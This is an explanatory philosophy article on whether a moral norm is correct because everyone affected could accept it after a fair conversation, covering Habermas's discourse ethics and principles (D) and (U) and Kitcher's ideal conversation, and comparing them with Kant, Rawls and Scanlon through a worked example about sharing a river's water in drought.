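# Inclusive conversation among all affected parties as the standard of moral correctness

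## What does it mean to judge a norm by a conversation?

A moral norm is a general rule about how people should or may act, such as "keep your promises," "do not sell spoiled food," or "leave some water for the people downstream." Philosophers disagree about what makes such a rule correct. According to one family of answers, a norm is correct if everyone it affects would accept it after a full conversation, held with good information and on fair terms.

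Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, called his version of this standard discourse ethics. Under its discourse principle (D), a norm is valid only if everyone possibly affected could agree to it in rational discourse. Under its universalization principle (U), they must all be able to freely accept the effects of everyone's following the norm. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, asks instead what people would settle on in an "ideal conversation". Its participants represent every affected perspective, use the best available information and commit to "mutual engagement", which means entering into one another's perspectives and looking for an outcome all can tolerate.

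### The river case

Suppose a river runs through a valley. Thirty farmers upstream water their crops from it, six hundred townspeople drink from it, and twenty fishers make their living near its mouth. People not yet born will depend on it too. In most years there is enough water for everyone, but dry years bring shortages, and the valley has no rule for sharing water then. Someone proposes that when the river falls below a marked level, each farm may draw only half of its usual amount. Is this halving rule right?

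A conversation about the rule starts with the people whose lives it would change. The farmers explain what half the water does to an orchard that took fifteen years to grow. The townspeople explain how low the river can fall before the taps run brown, and the fishers explain how many bad seasons the fish can survive. Somebody also has to speak for people not yet born. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Julia Hermann reports that Kitcher wants future people represented in conversations about climate change too. Everyone works from the same measurements of the flow, and nobody may get their way by threatening to shut a sluice gate. The halving rule passes if everyone could accept it after this conversation. If the fishers could not, and had good grounds, it fails, however well it suits the other 630 people in the valley.

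Utilitarianism judges rules by welfare instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry describes it as the view that well-being is the only moral value and that people should promote it. In practice, this means adding up gains and losses across persons, so a small convenience for each of six hundred townspeople could outweigh the ruin of twenty fishers. In the conversation, each fisher can object on his or her own account, and the outcome depends on what people can accept rather than on a total. The two methods may still pick the same rule, since people who argue about water will argue mostly about who gets hurt, and a participant may well accept a loss because it spares others a worse one.

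A believer in divine command would ask what God has ordered, and would count the opinions of farmers and fishers only so far as God had told people to consult them. *Naturalising Kant* (Kitcher, 2022) offers a speculative history of this kind of authority. Kitcher thinks human bands long settled their rules by discussion among all their members. Then people came to believe that unseen beings punished breaches of the code, and anyone who could convince others that they had access to those beings could dominate the discussion. The role passed from the shaman and the prophet to the priest, the rabbi, the sage, the philosopher and finally the professional ethicist. The evidence for how palaeolithic people deliberated is largely an analogy with present-day hunter-gatherers, and even if the history were true in every detail, it would not show that prophets or philosophers get things wrong. It does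 bring out that the prophet and the solitary philosopher, whose methods look opposed, each settle the matter for everybody.

Suppose a careful hydrologist with no stake in the valley studies the river for a year and concludes that the halving rule is right. She may be correct, but on the conversational view, whether she is depends on what the others could accept, however careful her study was. The philosophers from whom Habermas and Kitcher inherited the idea mostly thought that someone in her position could work out alone what the others would accept.

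### Lawmakers, choosers and objectors

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant imagines a "kingdom of ends", a union of rational beings under common laws that every member both makes and must obey. He arrives at it by setting aside the members' personal differences and the content of their private ends, and he holds that the lawmaking must be able to come from each member's own will. The members therefore don't need to meet, as a parliament would. A farmer can test a maxim, his personal principle of action, at home by asking whether he could will that everyone act on it.

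Kitcher finds two ideas of agreement in this picture. On the more obvious reading, perfectly rational lawmakers would rank all the possible laws identically, so it is hard to see what the other citizens add. On the less obvious reading, the lawmakers want different things but look for laws acceptable to all. In its weakest form, this second kind of agreement requires only that the sets of rules each person could live with, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, have at least one rule in common (A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ ≠ ∅).

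Some made-up numbers show the difference. Suppose the farmers can accept any cap of at least 45 percent of their ordinary draw, the townspeople any cap up to 60 percent, and the fishers any cap up to 50 percent. All three groups can then accept any cap from 45 to 50 percent, including the halving rule, although the farmers would prefer the highest and the fishers the lowest. If the fishers' limit were 40 percent instead, no cap would be acceptable to all three. The valley would need another kind of rule, perhaps one under which the town pays farmers for the water they leave in the river, and there may be no rule that all three groups can accept.

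The American philosopher George Herbert Mead gave Kant's idea a social basis. In an essay on ethics printed in *Mind Self and Society* (1934), he argued that people can judge in universal terms because they have learned to take the attitude of the whole community. Mead thought Kant's test was good at catching cheats. A farmer who secretly draws extra water, for example, depends on his neighbours not doing the same. The test is less useful where no standard exists yet. Water caps of 40, 50 and 60 percent could each serve as a universal law, so generalising one's principle is not enough to decide between them. Mead himself required a person to take into account every interest involved in the problem, including those that run against his own.

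In what Mead called "ideal role taking", an individual imagines being in everyone else's position. Habermas turned this into a real exchange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* entry, he holds that a person who has found a maxim she could will as a law for all must submit it to all the others for testing.

The American political philosopher John Rawls took the opposite approach. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, asks which principles of justice people would choose in an "original position" behind a "veil of ignorance". The parties know the general facts of economics and psychology but not their own class, talents, idea of a good life or generation. Rawls designed the device for the basic institutions of a society, not for anything as particular as a rule about one river, but the river example shows why the ignorance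 matters. Someone who might turn out to be a farmer, a fisher or a child born eighty years from now cannot tilt the rule in her own favour.

Behind the veil, all the parties are equally rational and have the same information, so the same arguments convince each of them. Rawls concludes that we can view their agreement from the standpoint of "one person selected at random". He imagines a referee who carries proposals between the parties, but then says the referee is unnecessary. Anyone can simulate the deliberations at any time by reasoning under the same restrictions.

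Kitcher objects that if the lawmakers are interchangeable, Kant's kingdom turns into "a monarchy or a democracy of clones", and that Rawls keeps this structure when he puts a single deliberator behind the veil. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry stresses that Rawls, unlike earlier writers on impartiality, conceived his standpoint socially, as a general agreement among representatives of the members of a society. It also records the objection that the choice is really that of one representative person. Kitcher's complaint is fair as a description, since Rawls's own text grants it.

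It is harder to say whether this describes a fault. Rawls excluded people's knowledge of themselves because he thought they would use it to bargain for advantage, and that requiring unanimity under full information would decide only a few rather obvious cases. Anyone who lets the farmers and the fishers deliberate knowing exactly who they are has to answer this objection. Kitcher answers that the differences between people are what moral inquiry has to work on, and that a deliberator who abstracts from them has lost sight of the problem.

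In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. People in his theory reason without the veil, so they know their own circumstances, and they compare objections one person at a time. Suppose a farmer would lose a third of her crop under the halving rule. She has an objection, but she cannot reasonably press it if every alternative would destroy some fisher's whole livelihood. Reaching that result doesn't require adding the fishers' losses together. Objections also need not concern well-being. A rule that shared out water by race might leave the farmer with as little water as a rule that shared it out by lot, yet she could reject the first because it is disrespectful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some prominence to this kind of complaint.

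Kitcher gives Scanlon partial credit for bringing other people back into moral judgment, as those to whom a decision-maker must be able to justify herself. But the decision still depends on a standard of reasonableness that is independent of history and social setting, and on Kitcher's reading any one reasonable person could apply it for everybody.

### What the agreement does, and whether it has to happen

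These theories differ in two ways that are easily confused. First, they differ on how agreement relates to correctness. On a constitutive reading, agreement in the right conversation makes a norm correct. On an evidential reading, agreement is a sign that the norm is correct by some independent measure, much as agreement among several doctors is a sign that a patient has measles but not the cause of it. Second, they differ on whether the conversation has to be actual, taking place among the affected people, or can be hypothetical, existing only in somebody's imagination, model or inference.

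The two distinctions cut across each other, which leaves four positions on the halving rule.

| | Actual conversation | Hypothetical conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Constitutive reading** | The halving rule is right because the people of the valley met, argued on fair terms and accepted it. | The halving rule is right because they would accept it if they argued on fair terms, whether or not they ever do. |
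| **Evidential reading** | Their acceptance at a real meeting is evidence that the rule is right by some other measure, such as the harm it prevents. | A sound prediction that they would accept it is evidence, at one further remove, that the rule is right by that other measure. |

Scanlon belongs in the top right-hand cell because he thinks the wrongness of an act consists in its being unjustifiable to others, which doesn't require anyone to meet. Habermas is harder to place, because (D) refers to what people *could* agree to, yet he insists on real discourse. The views in the left-hand column also face an obvious problem, since the unborn will not be at any meeting.

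### Cakes, trials and bets

Rawls supplies a vocabulary that helps with the first distinction. It sorts procedures by how they stand to a fair result.

A perfect procedure is sure to produce a result that is fair by some prior standard. For example, several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece, he will cut equally, because the others would leave him the smallest slice. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

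An imperfect procedure has a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, but following the procedure doesn't guarantee that outcome. For example, a criminal trial ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. However much lawyers improve the rules of evidence, honest juries will still sometimes convict innocent people.

With a pure procedure, there is no prior standard for the result, which is fair because a fair procedure produced it. If friends spend an evening betting at even odds, willingly and without cheating, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, makes the same point with a lottery, where nobody in particular ought to win and the winner's claim comes entirely from the equal chance that each ticket had.

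On an evidential reading, a conversation about the river resembles a trial, because there is something to find out and discussing it well makes finding it more likely. On a constitutive reading, it resembles the evening of bets. Rawls cautions that a pure procedure makes its result fair only when people actually carry it out. Almost any distribution of money could have come from some series of fair bets, so a thief can't justify taking your money by showing that he could have won it fairly.

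The warning does not undermine Rawls's own original position, even though it is hypothetical and he says he means to use the notion of pure procedural justice there. The veil forces the same choice whoever does the reasoning, so there is a definite answer to what the parties would choose. Nothing guarantees a single answer among farmers and fishers who know who they are. With the numbers given earlier, a fair conversation among them might end at a cap of 45 percent or 50 percent, so the claim that they could have agreed shows, alone, at most that either cap would be acceptable.

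### Correct and legitimate

A decision can be legitimate and still morally wrong. Suppose the valley's elected council holds open hearings, follows its own rules and votes to let the farms draw 80 percent of the water in dry years, which ruins the fishers. The council had the authority to decide, and its officers may enforce the rule, but that does not make the rule a good one. Someone can also impose a correct rule without authority, as when an engineer breaks into the sluice house and sets every gate to the right level.

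Legitimacy in this sense concerns who may decide for a group and how, while correctness concerns whether the norm is right. Rawls called legitimacy the weaker idea. He allowed that a legitimate decision could fall somewhat short of justice, but he thought a procedure would lose its legitimacy if its results became too unjust. Habermas also separates legitimacy from correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his later work (D) covers norms of action in general, (U) is the specifically moral principle, and a theory of law and democracy explains how a state makes legitimate law.

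Rawls and Habermas disagreed about how the ideas connect. According to a review of James Gordon Finlayson's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Rawls held that moral reasoning about justice fixes the essentials of a constitution before any democratic process begins, while Habermas held that a legitimate order has to come from the democratic process itself, without relying on moral principles fixed in advance. On either view, a majority on the council can be enough to bind the fishers, but it is not enough to meet a test of what everyone affected could accept. A fisher can obey the 80 percent rule and still consistently say it is wrong.

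## How does Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics test a norm?

Habermas's test starts from ordinary talk. Suppose that in the third week of a drought a townswoman calls across the fence to a farmer, "You should close your gate halfway. The river is below the mark." She is making three of what Habermas's theory of communication calls validity claims. She claims that the river really is below the mark (truth), that the rule behind her "should" is a good one (rightness), and that she means what she says and isn't just trying to get his water (sincerity). If the farmer accepts all three, he closes the gate halfway and they have nothing more to discuss.

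If he doubts the river's level, they can walk down and read the gauge. If he doubts her sincerity, he will have to watch what she does, since argument alone can hardly show that a person means what she says. But if he asks why the farms should give up half, he is challenging the rule itself, and they can no longer rely on it to settle what he ought to do. They could shout, haggle or leave it to the council, or they could argue about whether the rule is right, which Habermas calls practical discourse. "Discourse" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it covers only speech in which people give reasons to convince all the others to accept a disputed claim.

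Discourse ethics describes the rules of that argument and the condition a norm has to meet in it. Habermas developed the theory in essays between 1983 and about 1996, but he reworded its two main principles along the way and never gave it a single settled statement.

### The rules of the argument

Habermas sorts the rules of argument into three levels. The most basic are rules of logic and consistency. A farmer who calls it theft when the town takes water at night has to call it theft when he does the same. Then come the rules that make an argument a search for truth: people assert only what they believe, and when someone asks for a justification they either give one or explain why they won't. The remaining rules protect the argument from pressure and inequality. Habermas took his examples of these from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who had published a theory of practical discourse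 in 1978. In paraphrase:

1. Anyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. Every participant may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express his or her attitudes, desires and needs.
3. Nobody may use coercion, inside or outside the discussion, to keep a participant from exercising these rights.

The first rule admits the fishers, who own no land along the river. The second allows a schoolchild to question the hydrologist's measurements, and it allows a fisher to say that he wants to grow old in his father's trade without putting a price on that wish. Tenants' silence violates the third if they keep quiet because the last tenant who spoke up lost the lease. Habermas offered these rules as examples and never drew up a complete list.

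No village meeting has ever met these conditions. In *Morality and Ethical Life* (Habermas, 1988), Habermas calls them idealised and partly counterfactual, but he says that people who argue in earnest rely on them anyway. If the farmers claim to have convinced the fishers, for example, and it emerges that they locked the fishers out of the hall, they will have to withdraw the claim.

### Two principles, each worded twice

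The rules govern how people argue, and the principles (D) and (U) set the conditions a norm must meet to pass the test of argument. The table paraphrases the early and late wordings of both principles.

| | 1983 | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| **(D)** | A norm can claim validity only if it meets, or could meet, with everyone's approval as participants in a practical discourse. | A norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. |
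| **(U)** | A valid norm is one whose expected consequences and side effects for everyone's interests, supposing that people generally follow it, all those affected can accept and prefer to those of the known alternatives. | A norm is valid if and only if all concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each individual's interests and values. |

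(D) ties a norm's validity to agreement but doesn't specify what participants should consider before they agree. (U) adds that they should consider the norm's effects on people's interests. Habermas first compared (U) to the principle of induction. Scientists need induction to get from observations to a general law, and people in a practical discourse need a similar principle to get from facts about who gains and who loses to a general norm.

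In 1983, (D) was the principle of discourse ethics, and Habermas inferred it from (U). In the 1990s, when (D) had become the broader principle, he tried to derive (U) from (D) instead.

The 1983 wording of (U) gives a condition that every valid norm has to meet, but a norm could meet it and still be wrong. The later wording is stronger because "if and only if" makes meeting the condition enough for a norm to be valid. That phrase appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, which amends the published translation. The English text of *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas, 1998), an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, has only "when".

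Habermas also dropped the comparison with known alternatives. In the earlier water-cap example, all three groups can live with any cap from 45 to 50 percent, but the farmers like 50 best and the fishers 45. No cap in that range passes under the 1983 wording, because none is everyone's first choice, but they all pass under the later wording, which leaves the valley with many valid rules for one river. So the early version looks too strict and the later one too loose. Habermas's best reply is that the example treats what people want as settled before they start talking, whereas he expects the discussion to change it.

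### The halving rule under (U)

Suppose the valley tests the halving rule against (U) in its later form. The participants first consider what would happen if all thirty farms halved their draw in every dry year, leaving aside whether one farm's restraint would make a difference. The proposal comes from the valley's own quarrel. Habermas insists that the norms people test come from real life, not from the philosopher.

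Next they work out the foreseeable consequences and side effects. The river would stay high enough for the fish to survive. Some orchards would fail, pickers would lose a season's wages, and a few farmers would drill wells, which may lower the water under their neighbours' land. Only foreseeable effects can count against the rule. If an unknown parasite thrives in the higher water ten years later, people in the valley will have a reason to reopen the discussion, but it won't mean that anyone argued badly the first time.

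The participants then consider how these effects bear on each person's interests and values, so a picker's lost wages belong in the discussion no matter how much the town gains.

At this point people have to look at the rule from one another's positions. Beyond sympathy, Habermas asks that they be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others. A farmer who arrives saying that he needs his full draw of water may find, after an hour of questions from a fisher, that his need is to keep his trees alive, and that he could do this on half the water if he irrigated at night. In his introduction to *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (Habermas, 1990), the American philosopher Thomas McCarthy counts this as a main difference from social contract theories. A contract theory takes people's aims as given, while in practical discourse their needs and interests are open to discussion.

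Finally, each person says yes or no. Suppose the growers who planted recently say no, because saplings die on half the water and take years to replace. The others confirm this and propose an exception for trees under four years old. The amended rule has different effects, so it has to go through the whole test again. If everyone can then accept it, it is valid.

A valid rule can still be a bad fit for a particular situation. If a barn catches fire in August, the farmer may open the gate all the way, and nobody will think this refutes the halving rule. Following the legal theorist Klaus Günther, Habermas leaves such cases to a separate "discourse of application", in which people consider all the relevant features of the situation and ask which valid norm is appropriate.

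### Can anyone prove (U)?

A sceptic may ask why anyone should accept (U). Habermas wrote that he had to show the principle was more than the prejudice of well-educated white Western men, and he called this the most difficult part of the theory.

His colleague Karl-Otto Apel, with whom he developed discourse ethics, thought that the sceptic refutes himself. Apel's argument depends on performative contradiction, in which the act of saying something conflicts with what the speaker says. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves could be true, yet nobody can seriously assert them together, because anyone who asserts that it is raining presents himself as believing it. In an essay in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990), Apel gives a moral example. Someone asserts, as true, that he has no obligation to recognise all possible partners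 in argument as having equal rights. By offering this as true, he invites anyone to examine it and agree, so he already treats them as entitled to judge.

The usual objection to first principles is that anyone who tries to prove one must give reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop at a claim without justifying it. Apel replied that this assumes justifying something always means deriving it from something else. If people cannot even dispute a principle without relying on it, the circle shows that nobody who argues can do without it. He called this an ultimate justification.

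The obvious weakness is that people spend most of their lives doing things other than arguing. A farmer might treat the fishers as equals at Tuesday's meeting and open his sluice on Wednesday. Apel replies that argument differs from other activities because it is the only one in which people can justify a disputed claim of any kind, so the farmer has to return to it if he wants to show that he was right to open the sluice. This reply works only if the farmer cares about being in the right, and he may just want the water.

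Habermas used performative contradictions more modestly than Apel did, to identify the rules of discourse. He did not think that finding such a contradiction justifies those rules, or that any moral norm follows directly from the rules. The scholar Christoph Lumer reports that Habermas tried Apel's stronger argument in the manuscript of his 1983 book and then dropped it.

His own argument for (U) combines the rules of discourse with what he called a weak idea of normative justification, meaning roughly a grasp of what it is to give people reasons for a norm. In *Communicative Ethics* it goes like this:

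1. People who argue about a norm are trying to convince one another. They therefore presuppose that nobody with something relevant to contribute is shut out, that all have an equal chance to contribute, that everyone means what they say, and that nobody is under coercion.
2. Since all those concerned are present with an equal voice, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests and values can affect the outcome.
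3. Since there is no deception or coercion, nothing but reasons can decide it.
4. Since the participants are aiming at agreement, they accept the norm jointly or not at all.
5. So the norms that come through are those whose effects on each person everyone can accept jointly and without coercion, which is what (U) requires.

The second step doesn't follow. The rules of discourse give a fisher the right to speak, but they don't settle how much weight the others should give to what he says, or whether the discussion should be about people's interests. Suppose everyone in a valley, including the fishers, believes that the river god gave the water to the families who dug the first channels. At an open meeting where all may speak and nobody lies or threatens, they agree that the old families should have the water, without considering how this will affect anyone's livelihood. They have kept every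 rule and given each other what they all regard as good reasons, but they have not used (U). To rule this out, Habermas has to add that a norm must be justified by its effects on everyone's interests. But that idea of justification is no longer weak, and it already contains most of (U).

Critics often made the related objection that the argument is circular because the rules of discourse are already moral rules. Habermas answered that these rules give people rights and duties only as participants in an argument. Letting everyone into the discussion, for instance, does not establish that any norm binds them outside it. This answers the charge of circularity but makes the derivation harder, because Habermas must now derive a moral principle from premises with no moral content. James Gordon Finlayson argues in *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* (2000) that this can't be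 done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics and hardly any of his followers think the derivation works, with William Rehg as the possible exception.

### Two ways to keep the principle

Habermas gradually backed away from the proof. In the 1990s he described (U) as a proposal reached "abductively", that is, by inference to the best explanation, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. Finlayson thinks this is the best way to understand (U).

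Habermas illustrates what (U) is meant to explain with a story about a community whose shared religion and way of life have broken up. Its members still argue about right and wrong as if there were answers. They don't want to settle their conflicts by force or mere compromise, and they try and fail to agree on what a good life is. All they still share is the practice of arguing, so any replacement for their old common ground has to come from that practice. (U) would then explain how they can be right to keep arguing as if there were answers.

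This is a reasonable way to support a principle, but it doesn't compel a sceptic, who might say that people argue about morality as if it had answers because they were brought up to. Habermas's explanation also depends on his theory of modernisation, according to which societies learn as they leave their traditions behind. The critical theorist Amy Allen objects that this amounts to treating European modernity as the more advanced stage of development. Habermas anticipated the suspicion of Eurocentrism and thought he could dispel it by deriving (U) from presuppositions that people in every culture make when they argue. But almost nobody accepts that derivation, so Allen's objection stands until someone finds a better answer.

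The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued, more simply, that (U) is redundant and that (D) is enough if its defenders openly add two moral premises, universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Universal respect means, roughly, that everyone who can speak and act has a right to take part in the moral conversation. Egalitarian reciprocity means that everyone in it has the same rights to raise topics, ask questions and demand reasons. Both are close to Alexy's rules, but Benhabib presents them as moral commitments and does not think that people have to accept them simply by arguing.

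On Benhabib's account, a landowner who thinks that fishers don't count would be rejecting a moral premise, not contradicting himself, and the others would have to argue with him about that premise. Benhabib also has to admit that the conversation cannot be what makes equal respect correct, because people need to respect one another as equals before they can hold it properly. Hers still looks like the better position, because the attempt to do without moral premises has failed and most people who find a fair conversation attractive as a test of norms already accept her two premises.

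### What is right for everyone and what is good for us

In the early 1990s Habermas also narrowed the range of questions that (U) is meant to settle. He distinguished three kinds of practical question. Pragmatic questions are about the means to a given end, such as which pump wastes the least water. Ethical questions are about what is good for me or for us, such as whether this should remain a valley of orchards. The answer may be right for these families, with their history, and wrong for the people in the next valley. Moral questions, including the one about the halving rule, are about what is equally in everyone's interest. (U) applies only to moral questions, and no ethical value can outweigh a moral norm. Habermas later said that, strictly speaking, he should have renamed his theory "the discourse theory of morality".

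Habermas made this division because modern life is so varied. As McCarthy puts it in his introduction, philosophers can no longer plausibly tell everybody how to live, but a theory of how to judge fairly between people who live differently may still be possible. For example, a family that grows fruit and a family that fishes can disagree about what makes a life worthwhile and still agree on how to share a river.

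The valley's residents have trouble saying what is equally in everyone's interest, because people's interests depend partly on what they value. The town can compensate the fishers with cash or cannery jobs if fishing is only a way to earn money, but not if life at the river mouth is a large part of what these twenty people live for. So the residents cannot answer the moral question about the halving rule without addressing the ethical question about fishing. Habermas concedes this in his 1990s wording of (U), which refers to people's values as well as their interests.

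Benhabib, McCarthy and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that Habermas could not keep the right and the good apart. Matthias Kettner, a philosopher in the same tradition, thought he had separated them only by "terminological fiat". Habermas granted that a "remnant of the good at the core of the right" existed. He took this remnant to be the solidarity on which any morality rests, so he didn't regard it as a threat. People become individuals only by growing up among others, so a morality that protects individuals must also protect the relationships between them.

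Benhabib also objected, drawing on the psychologist Carol Gilligan's work on care, that if morality is only about justice, much of what women have traditionally done for other people is excluded as a private matter. When the taps run brown, somebody has to carry clean water to a bedridden parent, and a meeting about dividing up the river may never discuss who should do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this refutes Habermas, since his participants are supposed to take up the perspectives of particular people, not a general "other". Alexy's second rule would also allow the carer to raise the question. But if participants can raise such questions, nobody can sort the agenda into moral and ethical items before the meeting. The distinction is easier to defend as one between two questions people can ask about the same rule, and Habermas did allow that many issues can be discussed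 in both ways.

### When one person says no

Under (U), all 650 people in the valley must accept the halving rule. Suppose the owner of the farm furthest upstream hears everyone out and still refuses. If his refusal stands, the rule is not valid, even if the other 649 accept it.

This gives him less power than a veto in an assembly would. There, a single no keeps the existing arrangement in force, which would suit a man with the first claim on the river. Under (U), the existing arrangement has to pass the same test as any other. Letting every farm draw what it likes is also a general practice with consequences, and the fishers will reject it. The farmer's objection can stop the others from saying that the halving rule is right, but it doesn't make it right for him to take all the water he wants.

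Habermas also restricts what counts as accepting or refusing. People must reach an *Einverständnis*, an agreement based on reasons that convince them, rather than a *Vereinbarung*, a contract that each party signs because it serves his own ends. Suppose the upstream farmer says that half the water will kill his young trees and that he has no other income. The others can check this, weigh it and change the rule. If he says instead that he will agree once the town buys him a new pump, he tells them nothing about whether the rule is right, because he could make the same demand under any rule. A rule under which the town compensates every farm for lost crops may still be better, but the reason for paying would then be the loss, which everyone can assess, and not the farmer's power to delay an agreement.

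Apel gives further reasons to distinguish argument from bargaining. He is answering the philosopher Hermann Lübbe, who thought that interested parties justify norms well enough by finding a common goal and negotiating, as states do over whaling quotas. Apel points out that gangs can do this too, if their common goal is to trade in drugs undisturbed. A party that signs a bargain purely out of self-interest has reason to break it whenever it can do so safely. The terms depend partly on who can make the more effective threats. The parties can also agree at somebody else's expense, as the farmers and the town could if they divided the river between them and left the fishers with mud.

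It is fairly clear by now what a reasoned refusal is, but harder to say who decides whether a particular refusal is one. Habermas holds that agreement depends on each person's inalienable right to say yes or no and on each person's overcoming his egocentric point of view. These requirements conflict when one person holds out. If the other 649 may decide that the farmer is still thinking only of himself, they can discount any inconvenient refusal, and a rule can count as unanimously accepted despite objections. If only the farmer may decide, he can stubbornly block every rule by declaring that he has considered everyone's interests and still objects. (U) provides no way to choose between these options. Scanlon's theory does a little better here, because it includes a standard for comparing the farmer's objection with the objections to each alternative. Habermas leaves the comparison to the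 participants and relies on them to continue the discussion.

Habermas's universalization principle (U) refers to what people *could* accept, which helps his position somewhat. If a farmer rejects a rule for his valley, his refusal may show that the rule is wrong, or it may show that the discussion was too short or that he wasn't listening, and the residents can't tell which from a show of hands.

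Christopher McMahon, another critic, objects to the requirement that people accept a norm "jointly". If only a collective judgement makes the rule valid, a fisher deciding whether to accept it has nothing to judge until the others decide, and they are in the same position. A farmer who later broke the rule would also end the agreement that made it valid, so nobody could tell him that he had done wrong. This second problem seems less serious, because breaking a rule doesn't show that a person couldn't accept it. McMahon proposes instead that people judge separately what would satisfy everyone's interests, and that their judgements then coincide. The upstream farmer's rejection of the rule would then be one opinion about what is good for the whole valley, and it could be mistaken.

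People sometimes argue well and still disagree. In the early 1970s Habermas already allowed for compromise where they can find no interest that all of them share. The valley may have to settle for a compromise, or for a vote of its council. Apel saw a further difficulty for people who negotiate on behalf of others. Two leaders may both sincerely accept discourse ethics, but neither can be certain that the other does, and each is responsible for people who will suffer if that trust is misplaced. So they may have to bargain even though both would rather argue. Apel and Habermas never settled how far the theory should accommodate such constraints, and according to *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, their disagreement over this was growing around 2000.

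## How does Philip Kitcher's ideal conversation settle a moral problem?

Like Habermas, Kitcher wants people to convince one another with reasons, but he also wants them to take up one another's perspectives and let what they learn change their desires. He first described how this might work in *The Ethical Project* (2011), and gave a second, more procedural account in *Moral Progress* (2021).

Both books rest on a view about what morality is for. According to *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012), our ancestors could live in groups because they could adjust their wishes to the wishes of others, which Kitcher calls psychological altruism. But they did this only for some companions and on some occasions, and their frequent lapses led to fights and long sessions of peacemaking. To remedy these "altruism failures", people eventually worked out rules together, probably starting with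 rules for sharing and against violence. Ethics is therefore a kind of social technology. It improves as transport does, when people fix the faults of what they have without aiming at a perfect final system. The abstract of a lecture, *A method for moral progress* (Kitcher, 2022), calls this "progress from rather than progress to". Since the rules are a joint solution to a joint problem, Kitcher thinks there are no moral experts. A philosopher can propose a rule for sharing the river, or a way of discussing one, but has no authority to decide for the people of the valley.

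### Knowing what other people want

In the 2011 account, mutual engagement depends partly on what the participants know. They must not be wrong about the natural world, about what an action would do to other people, or about what other people want. They must also see how those wants would change in a discussion where everyone learned what the others wanted.

This last condition is hard to meet. Suppose a farmer knows that the fishers want the farms held to 30 percent of their usual draw. The fishers may not know that at 30 percent the orchards die, and that the cannery, which packs fruit as well as fish, would then close. If they knew, they might ask for 45 percent. The farmer has to respond to the wish they would have after hearing all this, so he has to predict how a conversation would change their minds. He could easily conclude that they would come to agree with him. The obvious safeguard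 is to tell them about the cannery and ask what they want.

Kitcher also counts belief in a transcendent being who issues commands as a factual error, and thinks a conversation that relies on such a belief is defective. Anyone who thinks the river god gave the water to the oldest families would have to argue for their share on other grounds. Kitcher expects many of the most bitter moral disputes to become easier once people give up such errors. He may be right, but he also says most people who have ever lived took their morality from some such authority, so he is asking most of them to concede a great deal before the conversation starts. Ten years later, Kitcher put the condition more mildly: participants should use well-supported information and never appeal dogmatically to premises whose credentials are in dispute. This is the better rule for the valley because it applies to a hydrologist's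 shaky model as much as to the river god.

### From filtering to balancing

Once they have the facts, the participants work on their own wishes, first filtering out any that conflict with parts of morality they already agree on. Suppose one farmer wants a high cap because he has an old quarrel with the fishers and would enjoy seeing them fail. Everyone in the valley, including him, agrees that people shouldn't set out to ruin one another, so he has to drop that wish. He can keep his wish to save his trees. But filtering works only as well as the existing agreement. If everyone believed that tenants ought to defer to landowners, a tenant would have to drop her wish for an equal share of the water.

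In the next step, which Kitcher calls primitive mirroring, each participant sees what the others want and changes his or her own preferences to give theirs some priority. As S. Joshua Thomas explains in *Beyond the Hall of Mirrors* (2014), Kitcher adapted the image from Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to judge their own conduct by seeing it reflected in other people's reactions.

Kitcher gives no formula for this, but made-up numbers can show how close it brings two people to agreement. Suppose a farmer wants a cap of 80 percent and a fisher wants 30. Each gives the other's wish a weight of *w* and his own a weight of 1 − *w*. The farmer's new preference is 80(1 − *w*) + 30*w*, and the fisher's is 30(1 − *w*) + 80*w*. If *w* is 0.2, the farmer moves to 70 and the fisher to 40, and they still disagree. They agree only if each gives the other's wish as much weight as his own. They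 then meet at 55, which is more than the 50 percent that the fishers could accept in the earlier example. If the farmer had initially wanted 100 percent, they would have met at 65, so simple sympathy between two people favors whichever of them wants more.

If wishes still conflict, each participant turns to extended mirroring and considers how other people react to those wishes, how people assess those reactions, how people assess the assessments, and so on. The fruit pickers might think that the farmer is right to fear for his trees but greedy to hope for a second crop. A fisher might discount the pickers' opinion because the farms pay their wages, and a schoolteacher might think this unfair, since the pickers have just criticised their own employer. Other people's judgements can correct for an outsized wish, which sympathy between two people could not.

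Nobody could finish the exercise. If all 650 people in the valley react to the conflict and everyone then assesses every reaction, there are 422,500 assessments. One more round produces about 275 million. Kitcher calls the sequence "indefinitely complex", and people can at most go a few steps along it and pay attention to the reactions that seem most likely to change their minds.

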